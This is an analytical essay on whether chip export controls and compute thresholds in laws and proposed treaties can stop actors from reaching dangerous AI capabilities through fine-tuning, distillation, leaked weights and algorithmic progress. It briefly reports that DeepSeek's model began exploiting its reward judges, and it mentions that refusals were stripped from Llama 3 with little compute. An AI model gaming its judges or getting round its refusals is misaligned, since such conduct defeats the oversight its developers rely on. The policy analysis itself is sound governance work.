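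Companies have since improved their security. Anthropic introduced stronger protections in May 2025 to stop criminals and other non-state attackers, but it did not claim they could keep out the most capable states.

People with permission to use a model have leaked its weights without having to break into the developer's computers. In 2023, Meta gave approved researchers access to its first LLaMA model, and somebody posted the weights publicly about a week later. In January 2024, the French company Mistral confirmed that an employee of one of its customers had leaked a quantised version of an older model. Neither leak involved the best model of its time.

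A state would still need chips to run many copies of a stolen model. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. With identical weights and similarly efficient chips, China could run about a seventh as many copies within its borders as the United States could. A small group that obtained the same weights might need only one server.

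## Whether the cheap routes need someone else's frontier run

The weights on that server have to come from somewhere, and a small group can't afford to pretrain a large model itself. The case for chip control therefore rests heavily on a dependence claim:

*An actor who can't carry out a frontier run can gain a dangerous capability by a low-compute route only if somebody else has carried one out and the actor can get the resulting weights or outputs.*

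An actor who relies on someone else's frontier run may need only one past run, or may need other people to keep carrying out new ones. If one past run is enough, a government that halts the largest training runs will be too late to prevent any ability that existing weights already provide. If the actor needs new runs, the halt will eventually stop the actor too.

### If every frontier run stopped tomorrow

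Fine-tuning needs weights that somebody has released or stolen. After a halt, people could keep fine-tuning the models they had already downloaded, but they would lose the gains that come with each better base model. In the chess experiments by Shen and colleagues, models with more pretraining were stronger after the same amount of reinforcement learning, so somebody stuck with an old base would probably end up with a weaker model for the same amount of further training.

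Distillation needs a teacher model, but this can be an open-weight model, whose developer can't revoke access to downloaded weights. Answers already collected from a closed model also remain usable after its owner cuts off access. However, distilled models seldom outperform their teachers. Without new teachers, developers who rely on distillation could catch up with the best model they could query, but then they would need another source of progress.

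Inference scaling needs a base model capable enough to use the extra tokens. The models people already have would still do better with larger token budgets, and users would probably find better ways to use them. But at some point extra tokens stop helping an older model, as happened with Sonnet 4.5 in AISI's hacking tests.

For all three routes, past runs have already supplied what an actor needs to reach the level of today's open models, and perhaps somewhat more. No government can undo this, because nobody can recall the copies. Whether actors need new frontier runs matters only for abilities beyond that level, which only closed models now have.

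### How far open models trail closed ones

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag of each major open-weight model by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached its score on a common index. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days before Moonshot published the weights on November 4. No open model had done better by December 3, so the lag had grown to 93 days. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

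Earlier releases show no steady trend. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when Meta released it in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind.

In hacking, the lag is longer. Barry reported in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) that the best open model on Epoch AI's cyber index, Z.AI's GLM-5.3, scored about as well as the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. GLM-5.2 matched a Claude model released four months before it on 70 short tasks, but in simulated networks it got only as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it has fewer of those tests.

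AISI and Epoch AI used different tests, so their figures don't show that the lag grew between July and October, though it could have. In April, two closed models made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had ever seen. AISI warned that its July result did not predict whether open models would make similar jumps.

The measured lag also depends on the choice of questions. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models lag by four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. Developers can tune a model to do well on questions they know, so the private figure may be closer to what a user would notice on unfamiliar work. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months on its general index in the first part of 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found a lag of 4.4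 months by comparing the length of tasks that open and closed models can complete.

All these estimates count from the date a company releases a model, not the date it first has one that good. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026) argues that this makes Chinese developers look closer to the frontier than they are, because OpenAI and Anthropic tend to take months to release a model and Z.AI probably takes days. A company that found a dangerous ability in an unreleased model might therefore have much longer than three months to warn people before anyone could download something similar. The public can see the ability for itself only after the release, so it has only the shorter period.

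### Slowing the leaders while releases continue

If a treaty slowed the largest training runs but still let developers publish weights, its effect on the followers' lag would depend on how much they rely on the leaders. Epoch AI's average gap was eight index points, or four months, which implies that the leaders were gaining about two points a month. Suppose the treaty cuts that rate to one point a month.

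If the followers only copy, they stay eight points behind, and the treaty slows them to one point a month too. Each new ability then reaches open models eight months after it appears in closed ones, instead of four, which doubles the time that defenders have. But if the followers can keep gaining two points a month by themselves, they close the gap by one point a month, and the time that defenders have shrinks to nothing over eight months.

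Slowing the leading developers still delays new abilities, which may be the main purpose of such a treaty. But in either case, the treaty doesn't stop an ability from spreading once somebody publishes a model that has it. In hacking, today's lag between closed and open models would give software companies and hospitals about half a year to fix the vulnerabilities that the best closed models can find, unless the treaty also restricted the release of weights.

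Chinese companies could be a few months behind because they copy American models or because they use similar methods with fewer chips, and we can't tell from the lag alone which explanation is closer to the truth. We would have to see what happens when they lose access to American models, and something like that began to happen in late 2026.

### Two restrictions at once

Since November 2023, exporters have needed an American licence to send advanced AI chips to a company headquartered in China, even if its data centre is in another country. BIS, the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, confirmed this in May in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). But a Chinese company could still rent someone else's chips. *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (Cornelißen, 2026) cites a report by the technology outlet The Information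 that Nvidia chips abroad were crucial to the development of Kimi K3.

A rule that took effect on November 19 restricts such rentals, which BIS (2026) described as a way around the existing controls. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows the chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies from China or certain other countries. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (Morrison Foerster, 2026), a law firm alert, puts the limit at 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure based on a chip's speed and the length of the numbers it handles. Cornelißen converts this to about 750 H100s or 330 of Nvidia's newer B200s.

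The limit applies jointly to data centres that are linked and work as one. Those that were already above it have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue the service. The same rule that tightened these controls on chips also abolished an export control on certain model weights, which BIS had announced in 2025 it would not enforce.

*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters article from November 26 carried by The Business Times, describes difficulties at two Chinese developers, citing people familiar with the companies. Z.AI had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about three trillion parameters, in November but had not. One of these people blamed the delay partly on American companies' better defences against distillation, and thought the new chip rule could push the release into early 2027 or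 later. Moonshot expected the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all its overseas computing.

Defences against distillation restrict only access to a teacher model, so if they delayed GLM-5.5, Z.AI relies to some extent on other companies' new frontier runs. Moonshot's forecast, by contrast, is about chips. A company that needs rented GPUs to train models of almost three trillion parameters is not on a low-compute route. If the forecast proves right, it will show that chip controls can slow such a company, but not that the company depends on anyone else's model.

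Moonshot also switched to distilling Google and Meta models after OpenAI and Anthropic made theirs harder to copy, according to a source cited by Constantin (2026) in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*. Losing its preferred teacher models slowed the company, but it still had others to use. Cutting off the supply would require every developer of a strong model to have good defences and keep its weights private.

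Raschka's measure of the lag grows by a day for every day without a better open model, so a longer interval between Moonshot's releases could increase it. If Moonshot were the only open developer near the frontier and each of its releases arrived 64 days behind, the lag would reach about eight months just before a new release. With a year between releases, it would reach 14 months. But another developer could release a better open model in the meantime, as Z.AI has already tried to do.

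### GLM-5.4 and the limits of a short record

On November 23, Z.AI released GLM-5.4, which is built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. *GLM-5.4 Runs Its Middle Layers Twice* (Maier, 2026) explains that each token passes through one block of layers twice, using the same weights. This lets the model do more arithmetic per token without needing more memory for its weights. Z.AI says this makes it comparable to models with two to three trillion parameters. If that is true, the company got the benefit of a much larger model without pretraining one.

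Z.AI's claim is hard to assess because Maier found no benchmark scores for the model in the release. Z.AI also had an obvious reason to praise the model, which came out in the month it had planned to release a larger one. Even if the design works as well as Z.AI says, it replaces parameters with extra computation, so its success wouldn't show whether the company could have built the model without learning from American ones.

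The evidence of a slowdown is not much stronger. The chip rule can't explain much of Z.AI's missed November date, because the rule took effect with eleven days of the month left and gave existing data centres three months to comply. Better defences against distillation might explain the delay, but a developer that makes its model four times larger can be a few weeks late for many reasons. The sources are anonymous, and people inside a company may prefer to blame a foreign government for a delay. The claims about Moonshot's next major model are all forecasts that assume the company loses all its overseas computing, which hadn't happened.

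When both restrictions apply at once, their effects are also hard to separate. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), a memo from an American think tank, argues that chips rented abroad help Chinese companies use what they have distilled and free their scarce domestic chips for other work. If so, losing both distillation and rented chips may hurt a company more than the two separate losses added together.

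The next year may help show whether chips or defences against distillation constrain the two companies more, because they get their computing capacity in different ways. Constantin reports that Z.AI has partly switched on its own data centre with Chinese chips, whereas Moonshot depends on renting capacity abroad and is looking for it in Europe. If Moonshot slows down much more than Z.AI by mid-2027, chips are probably the tighter constraint. If both slow down equally, the defences against distillation become a more likely cause. The companies differ in many other ways, though, and the comparison would mean little if Moonshot found all the capacity it needed in Europe.

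### Improvement without a stronger teacher

The best counter-example to a continuing need for other people's frontier runs is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the version of DeepSeek's reasoning model that learned by reinforcement learning alone. For each problem, the model made 16 attempts and a program marked the answers. DeepSeek then compared every attempt with the others in its group:

advantage of an attempt = (its reward − the group's average reward) ÷ the group's standard deviation

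The algorithm makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose that four of the 16 answers are right, and that the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so a right answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and a wrong one gets −0.58. If all 16 answers are wrong, they get the same reward and the model learns nothing from comparing them.

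The method therefore needs a base model that already succeeds sometimes, as Qu's review also found. DeepSeek's base model solved 15.6% of the AIME problems before this training. At that rate, 16 attempts at a problem have a 93% chance of producing at least one right answer.

After 10,400 steps, R1-Zero scored 77.9% on AIME, well above the average human competitor, and 86.7% when it answered each problem 16 times and gave its most common answer. It learned to check its work and try other approaches without being shown how. *DeepSeek-R1* also reports strong results in programming competitions and graduate-level science.

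The training relied on tasks that a program could mark. DeepSeek chose not to use a trained model to judge reasoning problems, because a model can learn to exploit its judge's mistakes during long training. R1-Zero was poor at writing and general questions, and it mixed English and Chinese in the same answer. DeepSeek did need trained judges to make the finished R1 a useful assistant. It used the ones that scored helpfulness and safety only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because the model began to exploit them. But the comparisons used to train the helpfulness judge came from DeepSeek-V3, the company's own earlier model, so even this step did not need a stronger teacher.

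What R1-Zero could not do without was V3's pretraining, which took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The 101,000 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning come to

101,000 × 3,600 × (3 × 10^14) ≈ 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP

if the chips ran at 30% of an H100's peak speed. That is about 3% of the compute that went into the base. R1-Zero is therefore not an example of a capable model that somebody made with little compute. It shows that the large run can be the developer's own, apart from whatever V3 picked up from the OpenAI answers among its web pages.

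The run was also well below the 10^26 FLOP yardstick. At the same efficiency, 2,000 H100s could repeat V3's pretraining in about two months. A company with a data centre's full 750-chip allowance under the November rule could do it in less than six months. The chip time would cost roughly $5.5 million at $1.80 an hour, before salaries and failed experiments. Most small groups could not afford this, but a company or a state could reach this level of capability without relying on someone else's frontier run. They may still need one to match today's best models, which no published experiment has done in this way.

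GLM-5.3, which Z.AI announced in August 2026, comes closer to the frontier but is a less clear-cut example. Interconnects reports that it has the same base as GLM-5.2 and that all its gains came from more post-training. GLM-5.3 overtook Kimi K3 on many benchmarks with about a quarter of the parameters. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known security flaws, which was higher than Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Epoch AI's broader cyber index later put it six to seven months behind, which is a reason not to rely on a single test.

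Interconnects argues that distillation can't account for most of this. Z.AI credits a wider range of practice tasks and more compute used on them, neither of which a teacher's answers can supply. But American companies have accused Z.AI of distillation too, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of GLM-5.3 came from a teacher. The model may also have benefited from practice tasks bought from American suppliers. Interconnects mentions reports that American data companies sell Chinese developers many of the tasks that American laboratories use, though it is unsure of the scale. Such sales would make Chinese companies dependent on American suppliers in a way that neither chip controls nor defences against distillation affect.

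This kind of training suits hacking, so it is a little surprising that open models are further behind at hacking than on general tests. Perhaps the leading American companies, which have far more compute, get even more out of the same kind of training.

An actor who wants to try a reinforcement learning run like R1-Zero's no longer has to pretrain a base model, because Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights are public. That model has 104 billion active parameters, compared with DeepSeek-V3's 37 billion, so a run as long as R1-Zero's would take about 2.8 times as much compute, or 284,000 H100-hours. At $1.80 an hour, this would cost about $510,000, and 750 H100s could finish it in 16 days. The gain might be small, as it was when OpenAI tried to make gpt-oss better at hacking, because Moonshot has already given the model a great deal of reinforcement learning. Nobody has published the result of such an attempt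 on a model of this size.

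## How fast the training compute for a given capability is falling

An actor who could pretrain a capable enough model from scratch would not need anyone else's weights or outputs, so the dependence claim would no longer hold. Whether a small cluster will ever be enough depends on how fast algorithmic progress lowers the compute required.

A dangerous capability that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today would take 14 years to train on 750 H100s, roughly a data centre's allowance under the November rule. If better methods cut the requirement to 10^24 FLOP, the same chips would finish in 52 days, and the chip time would cost about $1.7 million at $1.80 per chip-hour. A legal threshold fixed at 10^26 FLOP would then be a hundred times too high to cover the run.

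### From 3-fold to 60-fold a year

The lowest of the common estimates is that the pretraining compute needed for a given level of capability falls about 3-fold a year. It comes from a 2024 paper by Anson Ho and others. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), an analysis on MIRI's website, calls that paper the canonical one. The paper's data cover pretraining from 2012 to 2023, so the estimate excludes later gains from reinforcement learning.

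Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, started from benchmark scores instead, which also reflect post-training. They used 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, to place all the models on a single scale of capability. They then assumed that

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is the amount that capability rises with compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms. To estimate k, they compared models of different sizes within three generations of Meta's Llama, because Meta used one recipe for each generation. The average was 0.168. Among the most capable models of each period, b rose by 0.297 a year. If capability stays the same while b rises by 0.297, then k × ln(training compute) must fall by 0.297, so each year the compute required falls by a factor of

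exp(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

The estimated rate of decline depends heavily on k. Using the first Llama generation to estimate k gives a 5-fold fall a year, Llama 2 gives 4-fold and Llama 3.1 gives 20-fold. The full range of uncertainty runs from no fall to 50-fold a year. Ho and colleagues trust the Llama 3.1 figure least. When they tracked the models with the best algorithms instead of the most capable models, their central estimate rose to 9-fold a year.

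The MIRI analysis measures how quickly the training compute needed to match a given level of capability falls after a model first reaches that level. For each of a series of scores on a general index, it takes the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached the score with less training compute than any model before them, and fits a line through them. The median line falls 16-fold a year. An average weighted toward the lines the author trusted falls 57-fold a year, rounded to 60 in the title.

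The table shows how long it would take, at each rate, for a 10^26 FLOP capability to come within reach of smaller actors. The first waiting time is for a 100-fold fall in compute, calculated as the logarithm of 100 divided by the logarithm of the yearly factor. The last column is based on a cluster of 16 H100s, which can perform about 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP in a year. MIRI's draft treaty requires registration of clusters above that size.

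| Yearly fall in training compute | What the estimate measures | Years until the capability takes 10^24 FLOP | Years until 16 H100s could train it in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | Pretraining only, 2012–2023 | 4.2 | 5.9 |
| 6-fold | Progress among the most capable models, without distilled ones | 2.6 | 3.6 |
| 16-fold | Catching up, median | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| 60-fold | Catching up, weighted average | 1.1 | 1.6 |

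The uncertainty is larger than the table suggests. The catch-up analysis forecast a fall of about 20-fold over the following year, with an 80% chance that it would be between 2-fold and 200-fold. At rates within that range, a hundredfold fall would take between ten months and almost seven years.

### What pushes the catch-up figure up

Catching up is the right thing to measure for someone worried about a fixed capability, since it corresponds to what Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. But the 60-fold figure is fragile, because the individual lines ranged from about 2-fold to 30,000-fold a year and a few were based on only two or three models.

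One critic argued that Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3 were driving the result. Many people think their developers used huge amounts of compute to make up for inefficient training. If so, when a later model matches one of them with far less compute, part of the apparent progress is only the gap that already existed between an inefficient developer and its competitors. When the author repeated the analysis without the two models, the average fell to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold. The critic accepted that the two models were not the main cause of the result. The median therefore seems the safer figure.

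Other biases remain. Developers are more likely to have tuned newer models for the benchmarks. Newer models are also more likely to reason at length, which moves some of the compute from training to inference, which this measure doesn't count. Even so, the critic thought 3-fold was too low for catching up and forecast that the compute needed to match one DeepSeek model on the same index would fall about 13-fold in a year, so the two sides disagreed much less than the gap between 3-fold and 60-fold implies.

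Distillation complicates the figure further because a student model's training compute doesn't include the run that produced its teacher. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models for this reason, while the catch-up analysis was meant to include anything that helps followers. If distillation came into general use during the two years of the analysis and cut the compute for a given level 4-fold, it would account for a factor of two in each year. The median without it would then be 8-fold, close to the 9-fold that Ho and colleagues found for the best algorithms. The two estimates could therefore be compatible, although the 4-fold saving is an assumption supported only by Epoch AI's guess.

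A company that wants to reproduce an ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro can use that model as a teacher, so the faster catch-up rate applies. If only unreleased models have the ability, the company has no teacher and can expect something closer to the slower rate.

### Anthropic's disclosure

Estimates like these rely on outsiders' guesses about how much compute companies used to train closed models. On December 4, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of its models from that year had taken less than 10^26 FLOP to train. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said then that people had generally overestimated the compute used for Claude. In many cases, the models had taken considerably less. If outsiders have overestimated compute by more for recent models than for older ones, algorithms have been improving faster than the published rates imply.

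Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed the same thing in his essay that day and credited algorithmic progress, which he said had dominated the growth in capabilities. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the essay, says he also wrote that a developer that put no limits on its own research might stay at the frontier without ever doing a training run above 10^26 FLOP. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that McCandlish expects progress to speed up as AI takes over more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs hardly grow.

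Neither of them concludes that compute has stopped mattering. Kaplan calls it perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At $1.80 per chip-hour, a run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $170 million, so that quarter's spending would pay for almost 60 such runs. Much of the money must go on serving customers, but the final run can still be a small part of a leading company's budget.

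A cheap final run can therefore result from very expensive research. A small actor doesn't have to repeat the research, but it has to learn the results, which companies guard closely. McCandlish said that revealing even the training totals would put Anthropic at some competitive disadvantage. How fast training gets cheaper for everyone else depends partly on what developers publish and what their employees take with them to other companies.

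The disclosure is limited as evidence because it covers only released models, and Anthropic has stronger ones. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic's best internal model in November scored 186.3 on the company's capability index, compared with 179.4 for Fable 5.2, the best released model. Anthropic may also be unusual. McCandlish believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, though he can't see their figures.

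Past rates may also be a poor guide to the next few years. In November, AP (2026) reported an independent finding that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. If algorithmic gains also came twice as fast, a 6-fold yearly fall would become 36-fold, and a hundredfold fall would take 1.3 years instead of 2.6. The finding is hard to check. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators considered most informative, and much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

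Faster progress on one measure needn't mean faster progress on another. 机器之心 cites a METR analysis that found OpenAI's pretraining loss had been falling 4 to 10 times faster since early 2026, while improvement in its scores on a general capability index had not sped up nearly as much.

### How much time a verified pause would have

Publishing AI research matters most for plans that would slow AI development by monitoring chips. *AI 2040* (Larsen, Dean and colleagues, 2026) describes one called Plan A. In its scenario, the United States and China reach a deal in 2029, the world delays superintelligence until 2040, and developers publish all their AI research. Anyone could then read about the best methods, so the plan depends on keeping most of the world's chips under supervision. *Introducing Plan A*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reports that the planners think governments could track down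 98.5% of existing chips.

backslashN argues that the disclosure is really bad news for this plan and most others that rely on verifying compute. Publishing algorithms is safe only while unmonitored clusters are too small to make dangerous use of them, and that may soon stop being true, if it hasn't already. Another commenter drew two lessons from the news, that frontier models take less compute than people thought and that better algorithms are easier to find. Both would make a secret project easier, so a pause couldn't last as long.

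But the plan's scenario already allows for a secret project with computing power equal to about 500,000 H100s, which could finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in eight days. The plan relies on the rest of the world staying far ahead with the equivalent of about 200 million H100s, roughly half of them used for AI research. The planners also want supervised companies to improve their models mainly by adding compute, because that leaves fewer new algorithms for a secret project to copy. Anthropic's experience casts doubt on this part of the argument. If most recent gains came from algorithms, a project with few chips but many published ideas to draw on might make faster progress than the scenario allows.

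*Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* calls the modelling of secret projects a current best guess. It also mentions researcher Tom Davidson's worry that the plan would build up a huge stock of chips that companies could quickly turn to dangerous research if the deal collapsed. Limiting compute instead of algorithms could address this, and the planners think it would be easier to enforce. But algorithms would then keep improving, and a secret project could use them.

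Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, is less alarmed because the danger may lie with the largest models, which could have taken more than 10^26 FLOP to train. If Anthropic's Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP, and methods discovered since then make training three times as efficient, a developer using those methods would still need 10^26 FLOP to match it, and more to match Fable 5.2. Nesov guesses that the next, larger Claude model will take about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP. All these figures are guesses, but they fit what Anthropic has said.

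The reply implies only a modest delay. If a dangerous capability takes 3 × 10^26 FLOP today instead of 10^26, it will come within reach of any given cluster one year later if the compute required falls 3-fold a year, seven months later at 6-fold, and five months later at 16-fold. The speed of the fall matters more than the exact size of the largest Claude run. Similarly, lowering a compute threshold tenfold, as Anthropic has proposed, offsets about two years of progress at 3-fold and ten months at 16-fold.

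### Methods that work best in large runs

A small actor may not get the full benefit of a new method. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many improvements are scale-dependent, meaning that they help little or even do harm in small training runs but become more valuable as compute grows. In his hypothetical example, switching to a mixture of experts makes a run of 10^20 FLOP only 1.1 times as efficient but a run of 10^25 FLOP four times as efficient. If both a small group and a laboratory with 100,000 times as much compute made the switch, the laboratory's advantage in effective compute would grow to about 360,000 times.

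This can make a company's measure of its own progress misleading for everyone else. Davidson guesses that companies take their newest model and work out how much compute last year's methods would have needed to match it. If the new model took 3 × 10^25 FLOP and the old methods would have needed 10^26, the gain is about 3.3-fold. At last year's scale of 10^25 FLOP, the old methods might have needed 2.5 × 10^25 to match the new ones, a gain of only 2.5-fold. Davidson thinks the difference is small when a company measures progress every few months, because its runs don't grow much in between. For someone working with a hundredth of the compute, the difference could be much larger.

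Ho and colleagues assume that progress is equally fast at every scale because they had too little data to test this, and they note that it might be faster at 10^25 FLOP than at 10^21. If so, their estimate overstates how fast compute requirements fall for small actors. For example, if the requirement for a capability started at 10^26 FLOP, fell 6-fold a year until it reached 10^25, and then fell 3-fold a year, it would take 3.4 years to reach 10^24 FLOP, compared with 2.6 at a steady 6-fold. This problem affects the catch-up figures less because they come from the smaller runs themselves, so they already reflect how much the methods helped at that size.

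Scale-dependence also affects who can discover new methods. A technique that helps only above 10^25 FLOP would look useless in a small group's experiments. The group would have to learn about it from someone with a large cluster, and might still have too little compute to benefit from it.

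## How laws and proposed agreements count the cheap routes

A group that combines several low-compute routes may never do anything that a compute threshold covers. Suppose somebody publishes a model with 33 billion active parameters, trained on 5 trillion tokens using 10^24 FLOP. A small group downloads it and uses another 10^22 FLOP to train it on 50 billion tokens written by a stronger model that took 10^26 FLOP to train. At 30% of peak speed and $1.80 per chip-hour, the group's training would occupy 16 H100s for about 24 days and cost roughly $17,000. The group then lets the finished model use up to 50 million tokens on each task.

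This model's compute total depends on what a regulator counts. The original run and the group's training come to 1.01 × 10^24 FLOP. If the stronger model has 400 billion active parameters, it used another 4 × 10^22 FLOP to write the text, which brings the total to 1.05 × 10^24. Each task adds only 3.3 × 10^18 FLOP of inference. The total passes 10^25 FLOP only if the regulator also counts the stronger model's training, which brings it to 1.01 × 10^26.

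The table shows how the main rules treat each route. SB 53 is a California law that took effect in January 2026. For New York's RAISE Act, the table uses the version the legislature passed in June 2025. The last row covers MIRI's draft treaty.

| Rule | Main threshold | Further training by someone else | Training on a stronger model's outputs | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Creates new duties only above a third of the original compute | Counts the training and the making of synthetic data | Not counted |
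| SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP | Added to the original run | Counts only the training | Not counted |
| RAISE Act (2025 text) | 10^26 FLOP and $100 million | No separate rule | Covered if the teacher is above the threshold and the student costs over $5 million | Not counted |
| MIRI's draft | 10^24 FLOP | Needs approval above 10^22, banned above 10^23 | Counts only the training | Allowed |

### The European threshold

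The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, track incidents and protect the model with adequate cybersecurity. The Act's recitals count compute used for synthetic data generation toward the total, along with compute used for pretraining and fine-tuning.

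The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. It can inspect models, restrict access to them and fine a developer up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The EU has postponed the Act's rules on high-risk uses of AI to December 2027 and August 2028 (Xinhua, 2026, *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2*). By late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

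Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, people who modify someone else's model become providers, with duties of their own, only if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. The group in the example used 1%, so it would not become a provider under this rule. The Commission's *General FAQ* presents the threshold as support for innovation and acknowledges that most fine-tuning will fall below it.

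Someone who doesn't know the original model's training compute and can't estimate it has to use a fixed substitute. According to the law firm Freshfields, the substitute is a third of 10^25 FLOP for models with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for other general-purpose models. For the model in the example, the threshold would be 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a tenth of what it would be if the group knew the true figure. The group's own training would still be under it. But if the Commission also counted the 4 × 10^22 FLOP that the stronger model used to write the text, the group would be over, and would have to provide only some documentation about its modification. A customer of a closed model also can't know how much compute went into the answers it bought.

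The one-third rule applies only when someone other than the original developer modifies a model. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary of the guidelines, explains that when the original developer trains its model further, the result always counts as the same model. So a company that adds 10% to the compute of its own systemic-risk model stays responsible for what the model can now do, but if someone else downloads the weights and adds the same 10%, nobody has a new duty to test the result.

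The share of compute used for a modification is a poor measure of how much the modification matters. For example, Volkov removed the refusals from Llama 3 70B with about a nine-millionth of its pretraining compute.

### American rules

The revoked executive order required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but Pistillo and Villalobos found it unclear whether fine-tuning counted towards that figure. SB 53 uses the same threshold and makes clear that fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback count, according to a reader's comment on a MIRI post. The law adds their compute to that of the original run, but it doesn't count any compute used for a teacher model whose outputs the developer trained on. The model in the example is therefore about a hundred times below the threshold. SB 53's main duties also apply only to developers with annual revenue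 above $500 million, so a small group would be exempt however much compute it used.

California had earlier considered a stricter bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. According to Pistillo and Villalobos, it would have treated a fine-tuned version of a covered model as a new covered model if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP and cost over $10 million. Otherwise, the result would have counted as a "derivative" of the original. This is a sensible way to divide responsibility between two developers, but it wouldn't have applied to the example either, because the downloaded model was never above the threshold for a covered model.

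New York's legislature went furthest in covering distillation. The version of the RAISE Act that it passed in 2025 treated a model as a frontier model if its developer had distilled it from one above the threshold and the distilled model's compute cost more than $5 million. At $1.80 per chip-hour, $5 million buys about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. The group's training cost $17,000, or about $1.7 million with the original run included, and both figures are below $5 million. The governor signed the act in December 2025 with an agreement to bring it closer to SB 53, so the clause is more useful as a model for other legislators than as a guide to New York's current law.

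The teacher model also had to have been trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Anthropic says most of the Claude models it released in 2026 did not exceed that threshold. Someone could distil one of those models without triggering the clause, however much they spent.

The abolished export control on model weights had the same weakness. It covered only unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, so in the example it would have applied to a transfer of the stronger model's weights but not to the download the group relied on.

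Anthropic has proposed lowering the American trigger to 10^25 FLOP. This would cover many more of the leading companies' own models and probably the largest open ones. A model with Kimi K3's 104 billion active parameters passes 10^25 FLOP after training on about 16 trillion tokens, not much more than the 14.8 trillion that DeepSeek used for the much smaller V3. But DeepSeek-R1, gpt-oss-120b and the model in the example would stay below the threshold. Kimi K3's developer, Moonshot, is a Chinese company, and an American duty to test models would have little effect on what it publishes in China.

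### MIRI's three lines

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted MIRI's treaty to stop anyone from building AI that could destroy humanity. It sets three thresholds:

- Any training run above 10^22 FLOP needs advance approval, and inspectors may monitor it.
- Post-training above 10^23 FLOP is illegal. This includes any further training of a model that existed before the treaty.
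- Any training run above 10^24 FLOP is illegal.

These are far stricter than other proposals. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify AI agreements, compares eight proposals, only four of which give thresholds for training. The other three of those four would ban runs above 10^25 or 10^27 FLOP, but none of the three has a numerical ban on post-training. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) notes that experts disagree about whether a threshold should count anything besides pretraining.

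MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains how MIRI chose the thresholds. MIRI would prefer to limit capabilities directly, but developers can measure those only after training a model, when it may be too late. Nobody knows how much compute a superintelligence would take, so MIRI wants a large margin for error. The limit of 10^24 FLOP is a little below what DeepSeek used for V3, which was close to the best models of August 2025.

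The post-training limit is lower because by mid-2025 developers had already trained 50 to 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP, and many of those models' weights were public. Scher and colleagues think it is infeasible to stop people from using these models but feasible to stop large changes to them. They would start monitoring at 10^22 FLOP because hobbyists are unlikely to reach it by accident and models trained with that much compute have so far seemed harmless.

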